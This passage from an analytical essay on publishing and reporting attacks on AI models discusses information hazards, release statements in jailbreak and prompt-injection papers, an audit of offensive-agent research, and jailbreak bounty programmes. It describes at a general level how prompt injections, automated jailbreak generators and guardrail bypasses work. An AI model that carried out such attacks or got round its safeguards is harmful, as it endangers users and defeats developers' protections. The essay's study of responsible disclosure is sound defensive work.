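The best support for this argument would be evidence that developers repair published flaws faster than similar flaws reported only privately. The patching studies from the 2000s found this for software vendors.

Pressure works only on someone who can make the repair. In the jailbreak case, even if publication embarrassed every developer into installing the partial fix, raising *u*₁ from 95% to 100%, there would still be 360 successful attacks, compared with 160 if the finder had kept quiet. To match that lower number, publication would have to improve the fix from stopping 40% of attacks to stopping about 73%.

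Publishing an attack can help defenders more than attackers, because it attracts outside researchers who may find a better defence. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made a similar argument when his team released a language model in 2019. He had earlier criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He now accepted that they were, but still favoured release, saying that researchers needed access to the models to guard against misuse. Anyone who argues for release on these grounds should be able to say which defence it is likely to improve, and by roughly how much.

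### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes six ways the information can travel.

- A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
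- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. Merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible encourages others to try.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing people to something that is already public.
- A *template hazard* comes from an example that others imitate, such as a bad role model.
- A *signalling hazard* comes from what an act of communication reveals about the speaker. Able researchers may avoid an important subject because cranks are drawn to it.
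- An *evocation hazard* comes from the manner of presentation, as when a vivid account stirs feelings that a dry one would not.

The attention hazard is the most awkward for people who publish attacks. An adversary has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find the ones that work. Defenders who publish a careful account of their greatest vulnerabilities shorten that search, even if every item was already in print. Anyone who argues that attackers "already know" therefore has to show that attackers have noticed the information and recognised its value, which is harder than showing that it was published.

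Trying to suppress information can draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He notes that restrictions on information have often served the people who impose them, and that ignoring a hazard is frequently the best response because the benefits of information are so large. He describes a *norm hazard*, the danger that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of reporting the truth.

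Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, so his catalogue is not enough to decide whether to publish a given paper. It is more useful for helping an author who has checked only for dangerous specifics to notice other possible harms.

### Who should make the judgement

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) addresses such worries with six recommendations, two each for researchers, their managers, and the conferences and journals that publish their work.

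1. Researchers should report what their work adds and why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing power it used. The last figure helps others to judge who could afford to repeat the work.
2. Researchers should make it normal to discuss harmful consequences with colleagues.
3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a team can still change its plans.
4. Research leaders should praise people who identify harms, so that nobody fears losing funding or a publication for doing so.
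5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers assess how seriously the authors have considered the consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate review, by experts from several disciplines, to decide what to do about papers that carry serious risks.

Most of the organisation's advice is to disclose more. It recommends redaction, staged release and restricted access to code only in rare cases. Its advice also conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's on one point. On its project page, it suggests that researchers ask how soon another group will make the same discovery, and lists a rival's approaching publication as a possible trigger for release. This is sensible for one team deciding about one paper but risky as a rule for the whole field, because each team can cite the others as its reason to publish.

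An obvious objection to the scheme is that authors supply much of the risk assessment and also benefit from publication. Partnership on AI itself lists jobs, tenure, grants, citations and prestige among the rewards of publishing. It warns reviewers not to rely only on the risks that authors declare, since authors who expect rejection will be tempted to hide the worst ones. It also concedes that a thorough statement of risks could become a "roadmap" for misuse, and that a weak review could give people a false sense of security. Bostrom suggests involving less prejudiced outsiders as one response to information hazards, because scholars are very likely to think that their own field deserves support.

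Self-interest can also favour secrecy. Partnership on AI notes that some companies protect their intellectual property in the name of responsibility. In such cases, letting the employer instead of the author decide whether to publish would replace one bias with another.

The separate review in the sixth recommendation is the best answer of the six, but peer reviewers are already overworked, and AI researchers often post papers online without waiting for any review. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) proposes that companies send red-team results and a record of their repairs to a central body, which could hold them to account without publishing every attack. This would still leave out independent researchers unless they chose to report.

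Outsiders judging whether a paper should be published need its authors' help, because nobody else understands a new attack as well. The authors know how much skill the attack takes, but the developer can better measure how many attacks a fix would stop, and investigators who follow criminal groups know more about what those groups already use. A reviewer could ask each of them for that one estimate and the evidence behind it, instead of asking the authors whether the paper is safe to publish.

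## What attack papers release, withhold and share on request

Papers about attacks on AI systems often include a short statement of what the researchers published, what they withheld and whom they told. These statements differ widely, even between papers on similar attacks, because researchers have never agreed on a rule.

### Anthropic's release of 38,961 attacks

The lack of a rule already troubled the team that made the largest early release. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. The company published the conversations with each attacker's rating of their own success and an automatic score for the harmlessness of the model's replies. This release reaches the two highest rungs on the ladder of detail, since each conversation contains a finished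 attack and the model's replies. Before publication, the team removed conversations that a text filter had flagged for possible personal information.

The team published the data mainly because it had already proved useful for defence. They had trained a model on part of it to score replies for harm, then used that model to build two safer versions of their chatbot. Few outsiders could afford to collect such data themselves, since the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Many people had also used an earlier public set of about 5,000 adversarial conversations.

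On the other side, Ganguli and colleagues recognised that somebody could use the same data to train a deliberately harmful model. In June 2022 an independent researcher had done something similar with posts from an abusive internet forum. The conversations might also reveal weaknesses in systems already in use, upset readers, or give critics ugly quotations. Bad publicity harms the company rather than the public, and the team acknowledged that most organisations have strong incentives of this kind not to share their findings.

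"Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" released its dataset of attacks. The researchers decided to do so after reading a sample of the attacks and consulting academics and representatives of three other companies, who generally favoured release. They wrote that the research community "lacks shared norms and best practices" for releasing such findings, so they had decided largely alone and had probably missed important perspectives. They called for a neutral forum to discuss such decisions.

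Releasing the data was probably right, but the team had a weak basis for judging one of the risks. Some workers had asked the models how to make bombs or drugs, and only someone who knew the chemistry could judge how harmful the answers were. This mattered little with the models of 2022, but a team publishing the same kind of conversations with a much more capable model would need experts to read them first. The release was also incomplete, because Anthropic's staff had found successful types of attack that do not appear in the data.

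### Why other researchers want the artefacts

Publishing attacks later became a way to make results comparable. JailbreakBench, the subject of a chapter in Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), is an open benchmark with 100 harmful requests in ten categories and a public repository of jailbreak artefacts. Such a repository is useful largely because two teams that each report a success rate may have used different prompts, models and judges, meaning the people or programs that decide whether a reply counts as harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, mention an attack method that scored between 78% and 93% on JailbreakBench, although its developers had reported 100% success. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the drop to a stricter judge. If everyone can run the same prompts, a developer can at least test a new defence against the same attacks that defeated the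 old one.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) shows what can go wrong when nobody can inspect the material. Shaw audited a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. Of the benchmark's 43 attacks, 39 never reached the agent. The scoring program also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task required that tool. One small open model had a reported failure rate of 62.8%, but it fell for none of the attacks when Shaw delivered them all and scored them properly.

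Shaw warns that this doesn't make the model safe, because his attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker would adapt. The error matters for disclosure because the benchmark had saved only overall percentages, so nobody could have found the faults from the published results. Shaw found them by reading the program's code alongside its data. A reader who has only a paper and a success rate can't do this, and has to trust that the team calculated the rate correctly and reported it honestly.

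### Release statements in 2026

Some researchers published working attacks because attackers already had them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected hidden instructions that people had planted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to misdirect AI coding agents. The researchers released the live attacks as found so that developers could test against real inputs, and warned never to feed them to an agent that can act. They masked usernames and replaced any passwords or keys. This is close to the best case for the argument that attackers already know, since attackers wrote the material. But a collection still saves newcomers the search, which is the hazard Bostrom saw in drawing attention to public facts.

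The same argument is weaker when the researchers wrote the attacks. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) studies attempts to make AI agents weaken the encryption they are setting up. It releases its attack texts, arguing that anyone could easily reconstruct them and that withholding them would prevent others from checking the central claim. It also releases a tool that checks whether a configuration is safe, and describes the tool as more useful than the texts. The attack may well be easy to reinvent, but researchers who have just invented something are poorly placed to judge how hard it would be for others. They could have tested the claim by asking a few programmers to try.

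In other cases, researchers published only after giving companies time to respond. *GitInject* (2026) studied attacks on automated systems that use AI to build and test software. The researchers sent GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full instructions for reproducing the flaws, along with proposed countermeasures, and released working attacks once the agreed period had ended. As under Project Zero's deadlines, they did not wait for proof of a repair. They thought this acceptable because any maintainer who knew about the countermeasures could easily apply them. A further attack would have required a kind of harmful content that they refused to produce, so they described it only as a proposal and left it out of their count of confirmed attacks.

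*Voluntary Servitude* (2026), a study of attacks that exploit AI agents' response to safety warnings, had the widest notification. The researchers notified the provider of every model they tested and the vendors of four browser agents and two products meant to detect such attacks. Each notice included a defence and opened a 90-day embargo, which the researchers extended where a fix was under way. The paper prints the defence in full but only one example from each family of attacks. Other researchers can request the rest after the embargo.

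Two papers on automatic bug-finding reached opposite decisions about releasing their tools. *Ulysses* (2026) presents an agent that writes working exploits for flaws in web software that already have a public advisory. Its developers sent every exploit to the affected maintainers, but made the agent open source and asked people to use it only on code they own or have permission to examine. They acknowledged that someone could repurpose it to look for unknown flaws. *vEcho* (2026) describes a tool that found unknown flaws, some of them critical. Its developers reported these privately, obscured the details in the paper, and promised not to release any unrestricted tool that people could use directly for large-scale attacks. The decisions differ partly because one team worked on known flaws and the other on new ones. But a tool that can find new flaws has much the same uses whichever flaws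 its developers tested it on, and a request to use it only with permission won't stop anyone who wants to misuse it.

### Telling nobody because the attack is familiar

*ADVERSA* (2026) reports 15 long adversarial conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Its author, an independent researcher, published the testing framework and named the general types of attack, but withheld the successful prompts and the descriptions of two harmful goals. The researcher did not notify the three companies, reasoning that the types of attack were already well known and the tests had revealed no new technical vulnerability.

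The two decisions are hard to reconcile. The author withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help attackers. If so, the wording would also help the companies, which may know that a type of attack exists without knowing that their current model still fails on it. The author could have reported even a familiar attack to them without publishing anything more.

Alotaibi and Ahmed made a similar choice on a much larger scale. They built a program that generates and refines jailbreak prompts, ran it against 36 models from 11 families, and reported that it eventually succeeded on every request in their main tests. They say they notified no developer before submitting the paper because the harmful requests came from public benchmarks that developers already use, the strategies came from published research, and the paper does not include the full collection of successful attacks.

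Knowing that people ask for something harmful is different from knowing which prompt gets them an answer, so the first reason proves little. The second reason is better, but Alotaibi and Ahmed report that the program often finds combinations of strategies that were not in its original library. They say that in future they intend to notify developers first when their results include attack structures nobody has reported before. By their own description, some of these results may already include such structures. They offer to give the attacks to any affected developer on request, but this helps only developers who notice the paper.

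The table compares the ten release statements, including the one for a gated dataset, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026). A dash means the statement mentions nothing in that category.

| Paper | Public | Withheld or redacted | Available on request | Told before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADVERSA* | Testing framework, general types of attack | Successful prompts, two harmful goals | Full materials, from the author | No developer |
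| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Code, strategy library, starting prompts | Full collection of successful attacks | The collection, for affected developers | No developer |
| Shaw | Testing program and method | Attack suites and individual results, until the final version is public | – | – |
| *Voluntary Servitude* | One example per family, the defence | Full attack materials, during the embargo | Testing program now, attack materials after the embargo | Model providers, agent vendors, detector vendors |
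| *GitInject* | Framework with working attacks | – | – | GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| *Nothing Breaks* | Attack texts, testing program, checking tool | – | – | Nobody yet; notice promised before calling a named product exploitable |
| *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* | Live attacks as found | Usernames, passwords and keys | – | – |
| *Ulysses* | The agent | – | – | Maintainers of the affected software |
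| *vEcho* | Obscured accounts of the flaws | Unrestricted tools and attack data | – | Maintainers of the affected software |
| *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* | Code (planned) | – | Prompt texts, for bona fide researchers (planned) | Makers of the four source datasets (planned) |

### Withholding the examples but publishing the generator

Alotaibi and Ahmed withhold their collection of attacks but publish the program that produced it, with 58 attack strategies and a set of starting prompts, under a licence that lets anyone use it. The program needs only a gaming computer's graphics card. They point out that practitioners can use it to generate their own attacks. Attackers can do the same, so it is unclear what withholding the collection protects.

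People who download the program lack a head start because they don't get the attacks that had worked earlier. In the runs with surviving query records, the program needed a median of 24 queries to the target model for each harmful request, the size of its usual first batch of prompts. But in most runs that first batch included some of those earlier attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that they have not properly separated the effect of the stored attacks from the effect of the search.

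In one experiment, they switched off the store of earlier successes, reset what the program had learned about its strategies, and let it try 50 harmful requests for up to 100 rounds each. It succeeded on all 50 with one commercial model and on 49 with an open one, taking a median of three rounds with each. At the default settings, three rounds take 66 queries, 24 in the first and 21 in each of the next two. This roughly suggests that a newcomer without the withheld collection might need a few dozen more queries per request, which would do little to stop a determined attacker.

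These success rates may be too high. The same judge scores the attacks during the search and decides when to stop, so any reply it wrongly counts as harmful enters the results as a success. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain this and say an independent judge, not used in the search, should check a sample. The targets also don't include the leading models of late 2026. But unless the judge was wrong most of the time, the program can replace much of what Alotaibi and Ahmed withheld.

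Withholding still protects against people who would copy a prompt but would not install and run a program, and it keeps the harmful replies out of circulation. An attacker without a working prompt to copy may also send dozens of failed attacks, which a developer may notice, whereas a copied prompt might work the first time. These benefits apply mostly against the least skilled attackers.

A program that generates attack prompts stays useful longer than the prompts published with it, because it can search for new ones after developers block those. This also makes it valuable to defenders, who can run it again after each change to a model. Whether releasing the program does more good than harm therefore depends mainly on whether developers can use its results to improve their safeguards. If they can, the researchers should at least have sent them the results before releasing it.

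Shaw makes a more useful choice about what to withhold. His public program delivers and scores attacks but does not invent them, so withholding the attack suites does keep something from attackers. It also means that readers can't check his results until the final version of the paper is public, which is awkward because the paper is about uncheckable results. That date depends on publishing schedules, not on whether anyone has fixed the flaws.

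### How gated access works

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* describes the steps of gated access in some detail. The researchers gathered 1,554 prompts and used several language models to label each as a request for malicious code or for security knowledge. The models never answered the prompts, so the work produced no malicious programs.

The team first notifies the maintainers of the four older datasets that supplied the prompts, and gives them 14 days to review the release plan before anyone has access. It then makes its code public and puts the prompts on the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models and data, behind a request form or similar gate. It grants access to "bona fide researchers" who study how often models refuse harmful requests, how to make models safer, how models work internally, or related defensive questions. If the creator of a source dataset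 objects to the use of its text, the team promises to remove that text within 30 days. Two of the four datasets were released under open licences, and the team relies on a fair-use argument for the other two.

The gate protects little, because the prompts come from datasets that other researchers had already released, and a patient reader could assemble most of them. It mainly restricts access to the finished collection and its labels, which would save someone the work of sorting. The prompts are also requests that a model should refuse, not methods of getting past the refusal. The 14-day notice goes to people who make datasets rather than to companies that could change a model, so it addresses ownership and courtesy more than safety.

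Restricting access matters more when the material is new, as with the attack templates in *Voluntary Servitude*. The paper directs requests for them to an individual's email address and limits their use to research. *ADVERSA* offers summaries of its two withheld goals only to "verified" safety researchers, and its author also handles requests personally. Feffer and colleagues made a similar offer for the attacks in their 2026 experiments.

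Sharing on request leaves authors to decide which strangers are genuine and to keep answering requests for as long as the material is useful, perhaps long after they have changed jobs. A well-known university address is easy to trust, so independent researchers and people at less familiar institutions may be refused more often. Authors also have an interest in refusing critics who want to check their results. An outside custodian could apply the same test to everyone and keep the archive running, but somebody would have to pay for it.

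### An audit of 54 papers

Ten statements are too few to show what is normal. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audits 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on autonomous offensive agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a computer break-in. A search of a publications database found 35 of the papers, and the other 19 came from tracing work that cited two early papers in the field. The audit scores each paper on eleven dimensions.

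| Dimension | Result among the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 37% had one; another 31% had scattered remarks |
| Who is affected, and how they benefit | 56% named two or more groups; 44% named one |
| Harms and benefits | 37% discussed both; another 7% weighed them and stated a decision |
| Dual use | 35% gave a concrete example; another 22% mentioned it |
| Effect of better models in future | 4% considered greater harm; another 13% considered only improvement |
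| Protection of the experiment | 33% described at least two safeguards; another 57% described one |
| Review by an ethics board | 17% reported none where one might have been appropriate; 2% mentioned a screening |
| Reporting of new software flaws | One paper found new flaws, and its authors reported them |
| Reporting of guardrail bypasses | 17% used a bypass, and none reported it to the provider; another 6% chose a model with weaker guardrails |
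| Release of code or prompts | 39% released code; 11% printed attack prompts without full code; 7% withheld or gated code for security; 43% stated nothing |
| Advice for defenders | 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers; another 24% gave general advice |

While 57% of the papers recognised dual use, only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. Measures counted as concrete only if they involved reporting a flaw or bypass to those responsible, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defensive advice specific to AI attackers. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 15 offered no countermeasure, not even general advice about securing a network. Happe and Cito write that the safeguards commonly protect "the experiment, not the public". 91% of all the papers described how the researchers had kept the agent from damaging their own laboratory or test systems.

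Nine papers described bypassing guardrails, the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and none mentioned telling the company that made the model. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to treat a bypass as a routine step towards the real experiment rather than a finding worth reporting. Researchers on three other papers contacted providers about dangerous abilities they had observed, but those papers reported no bypass.

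Half the papers released code or attack prompts. Of these, 70% recognised dual use and 41% offered some kind of countermeasure, compared with 44% and 26% of the papers that released neither. Silence about code is therefore poor evidence of caution. Only four papers gave security as their reason for withholding or restricting code, while 23 gave no information about release.

The audit is limited to what researchers wrote in their papers. A team may have emailed a provider without reporting it, and Happe and Cito call such an absence a gap in reporting and do not mean it as an accusation. The first author scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with the second. Two language models then scored the papers again, and both authors reviewed the disagreements. Five of the 54 papers are the auditors' own, including one of the two used for tracing citations. Happe and Cito mark these openly,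 but other people might have judged the papers differently.

The headline ratio of roughly four to one also overstates the gap, because it uses a loose test for recognition and a strict one for mitigation. The 57% includes papers that merely mentioned dual use, while the 15% leaves out general defensive advice. The figures are 35% and 15% with the strict test on both sides, and 57% and 33% with the loose one, so the ratio is about two to one either way. Happe and Cito also calculate a deliberately generous ratio of 1.37 to one, which counts all unexplained withholding as a precaution and all laboratory safeguards as a sign of awareness.

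The sample leaves out benchmarks, tests of what models can do, and programs that only generate exploits, so its percentages are weak evidence about ordinary jailbreak papers. The finding on bypasses rests on nine papers, but it is still troubling that none of them records a report to the provider, since sending one takes almost no effort compared with building an attack agent.

### The conferences' new rules

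The audit's dimensions come partly from the Menlo Report, which Erin Kenneally and David Dittrich wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012 as an ethical guide to information technology research. It has four principles. Respect for persons covers matters such as consent, and beneficence means weighing harms against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The last, respect for law and public interest, extends a researcher's duties beyond a study's participants.

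The other source was the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. Publishing at a leading conference matters a great deal to a computer scientist's career, and all six reserve the right to reject a paper that breaks their rules. Happe and Cito compared the calls for papers and found that the conferences ask for different things. In the table, "conditional" covers both rules that apply only to some papers and items that a conference encourages but does not require.

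| Conference | Separate ethics section | Analysis of harms and benefits | Mitigations | Coordinated disclosure of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | – | Required | – | – |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
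| ACM AsiaCCS | – | – | – | – |

USENIX Security has the strictest ethics rules, requiring authors to identify who could be affected, weigh the harms, explain their decision to go ahead, and describe their mitigations or list the remaining risks. CCS refers authors to the same requirements when their work raises ethical questions. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devote only a sentence or two to ethics, which doesn't tell authors what a good statement contains. Most of the 54 papers would not have met the stricter rules, though most appeared before those rules existed. Only 37% had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and S&P require.

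Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much. Authors can satisfy most of them by describing the people affected and the possible harms, as many already do in attack papers. An experiment in an isolated laboratory usually needs no ethics review, and an agent that uses only known techniques finds no new flaw to disclose. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask directly what authors released, on what conditions, and how defenders can protect themselves. In their checklist, they also tell authors to consider how better models would change the risks and to report guardrail bypasses to the company concerned.

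Stricter rules on mitigation would conflict with open science, in which authors are expected to share enough for others to repeat their work. Withholding code is the easiest mitigation for authors, because it takes no extra work and makes their results harder to challenge. A conference that gave credit for withholding alone could end up with more papers like the benchmark that Shaw audited, whose errors could not be detected from the published figures. It could also reward authors for withholding examples even when their own public program can produce replacements.

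Authors can avoid some of this conflict by releasing the parts of a study separately. *Voluntary Servitude* gives defenders the defence and the scoring instructions at once but withholds the full attacks until the embargo ends. A reviewer could see everything in confidence before the public does, so that at least one outsider could check the results, though few reviewers would have time to rerun the attacks. Conferences could also require authors to explain what the released parts newly allow a reader to do. Alotaibi and Ahmed would then have had to say how quickly a newcomer could rebuild their withheld collection.

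## How AI flaws are reported to developers

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model first has to find a reporting channel that accepts that kind of flaw. Suppose she has a universal jailbreak that works on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and that it gets them to give advice on chemical weapons, among other things. She would report a hole in one company's website to that company's security team, but this jailbreak concerns four companies, and some of them do not treat it as a security flaw.

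### Finding an address

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. Among developers, Anthropic and Google each run one and OpenAI runs two. Three more belong to the security bodies CERT/CC, MITRE and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency). The other five are mostly public databases of AI failures, but they also include 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme covering any company's models, and an OECD reporting framework that has no public form yet.

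Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about these options, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Those who did had trouble finding out what would happen to a report. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports (Anthropic's form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database). Nine offer some way to make the flaw public, and eight have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. These counts reflect the operators' stated policies, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they get or pass them to competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw.

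The forms also ask for different things. OpenAI's security form has seven fields and MITRE's has 53. A short form is more likely to get filled in, but it may leave out what an engineer needs to repeat the attack. To identify the system, most forms ask only for the model's name, but "Claude", for instance, covers several models and versions, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, although the people who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this is critical for deciding what to handle first.

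A researcher who wanted to report an AI flaw to a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). If she gives up after the first report, the other companies' models stay exposed.

### What the researcher has to sign

The survey makes publishing a jailbreak look easier than it is, because most of the developers' forms it covers are for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts. Developers have separate programmes for jailbreaks or none. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) describes this situation. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for developers, including OpenAI, and released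 models for governments. Gleave therefore knows the system from inside, but he also has a stake in changing it, because the reforms he and Barton-Cooper want would give outside testers more influence and probably more work.

The table shows the routes they describe.

| Route, August 2026 | Jailbreaks accepted | Terms | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weapons-related bounty | From accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | Only with OpenAI's consent |
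| Anthropic's weapons-related bounty | From accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | From anyone, for Claude Fable 5 only | No non-disclosure agreement, no payment | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google | None in its disclosure programme | Feedback buttons inside the product | No terms |
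| SpaceXAI | None in its bounty programme | An email address | No terms |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | – | – |

The weapons-related bounties cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement forbids participants to reveal "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's applies to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither agreement has an end date, whereas software embargoes usually last a few months.

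Our researcher can apply to both bounties. If both accept her, her contract with the first company may stop her from telling the second what she found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the terms ambiguous on this point, and a careful person will read an ambiguous contract as forbidding her to speak. If neither accepts her, she has no official way to tell either company about the chemical-weapons advice.

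Someone reporting a flaw to Google can click a thumbs-down button and label the reply "Offensive/Unsafe", or report it as unlawful in their country. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found no place to describe the attack method rather than a single bad reply, and no assurance that anyone would act. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak there, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. This is a single case, so it does not show how often reports get no further reply.

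They suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help a victim prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who warned of this in 2024, and OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. This is good evidence that developers worry about liability, but not that any of them ignored a report for that reason. Outsiders would see the same silence if a developer had too few staff to handle reports.

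CERT/CC and 0DIN both accept reports about any company's systems and have processes for coordinating with those companies, so the complaint that researchers have "nowhere safe" to go is a little too strong. But few AI researchers know about CERT/CC, and neither organisation can make a developer respond.

### The developers' reasons

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes a programme built around single flaws unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

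Both sides may be right. A developer can often block a known attack quickly while the model remains open to the next one. Research by one of the two critics found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. That fits Google's view that fixing jailbreaks one at a time won't solve the problem. It is a fair reason not to pay a bounty for every variant, but it hardly justifies having no form on which researchers can describe a method. Engineers working on a long-term fix need examples too, and the form would require little from Google beyond staff time to read the submissions.

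Secrecy is easier to defend when a jailbreak gives help with weapons. Publishing our researcher's method before a fix would give it to people who want the chemical-weapons advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and they accept that non-disclosure agreements address a serious risk. A fix at one company does not end that risk, because the same prompts may work on another company's model and the output stays dangerous after any fix.

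These are good reasons to keep the harmful output secret permanently, and the exact prompts secret until every affected developer has had time to respond. They do not justify stopping the researcher from ever saying that the model failed. If the prompts also work on other companies' models, that is a reason to let her warn those companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements along these lines. A researcher would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe the work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed. She could also tell governments and other affected developers. The public would get the bottom two rungs of the ladder of detail in the first section, and the developers would get everything.

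Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a leading developer can accept at least some findings without a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may report the same jailbreak to other companies and may publish once they have agreed the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure made Anthropic more open about cyber than about weapons, since the company opened the programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5. The difference in subject may also matter, because defenders can often patch software flaws but cannot remove the body's vulnerability to a nerve agent.

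Confidentiality agreements can also hurt developers if capable people refuse to sign them. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for its GPT-5.5 model, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to its terms, and one with relevant interests wrote that a non-disclosure agreement in this area "is a lot to ask". Forum comments come from people who feel strongly enough to post, so they don't show how many good applicants OpenAI lost. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that many jailbreakers publish on X, which the agreements are meant to prevent. Anthropic has warned that a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

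### Who decides how serious it is

Once a report arrives, the developer usually decides how serious the flaw is, how much to pay and when to update its safeguards. In the weapons-related bounties, researchers do not see the criteria. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. Gleave reports that even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside several companies, finds that developers listen but dispute how serious the flaws are, set their own timetables and do not promise to act on any given finding.

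This account of the disputes comes from a tester, and the developer may sometimes be right. A model's instructions for making a toxin can alarm a computer scientist even when a chemist would find them useless. That is a reason to have a chemist assess them, and someone other than the developer could choose the chemist.

Longpre and colleagues describe a small trial of outside judgement at DEF CON in 2024. Participants received documents setting out what a model was meant to do, submitted statistical evidence that it did otherwise, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for bounties. Developers would publish criteria detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and an independent expert would hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and it would have to count the decision in published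 statistics. Some developers have begun developing shared severity scales, which would at least let an outsider see when two companies grade the same jailbreak differently.

### The legal risk of looking

To find her jailbreak, the researcher had to ask several models for things that their makers forbid users to request. A company that objects can close her account or threaten to sue. Many disclosure programmes offer security researchers a safe harbour, but if a programme excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not cover people who look for them. She can therefore be left unprotected, with nowhere to report what she found.

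In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect it from account suspensions. The second matters because researchers who are safe from lawsuits still can't test a model if they can't log in. They noted that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's open models, which researchers could download and attack on their own machines without risking suspension.

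By 2025 the group was asking for more than a safe harbour. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, grew out of a workshop held the year before. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better infrastructure for sharing findings. A safe harbour lets people look for flaws, but without these other measures their findings may not be acted on.

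Supporters of AI research had also tried to change the law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for another to cover research on generative AI, including tests for bias and other harmful output that might not count as security research. Supporters of the petition included academics, the bounty platform HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group.

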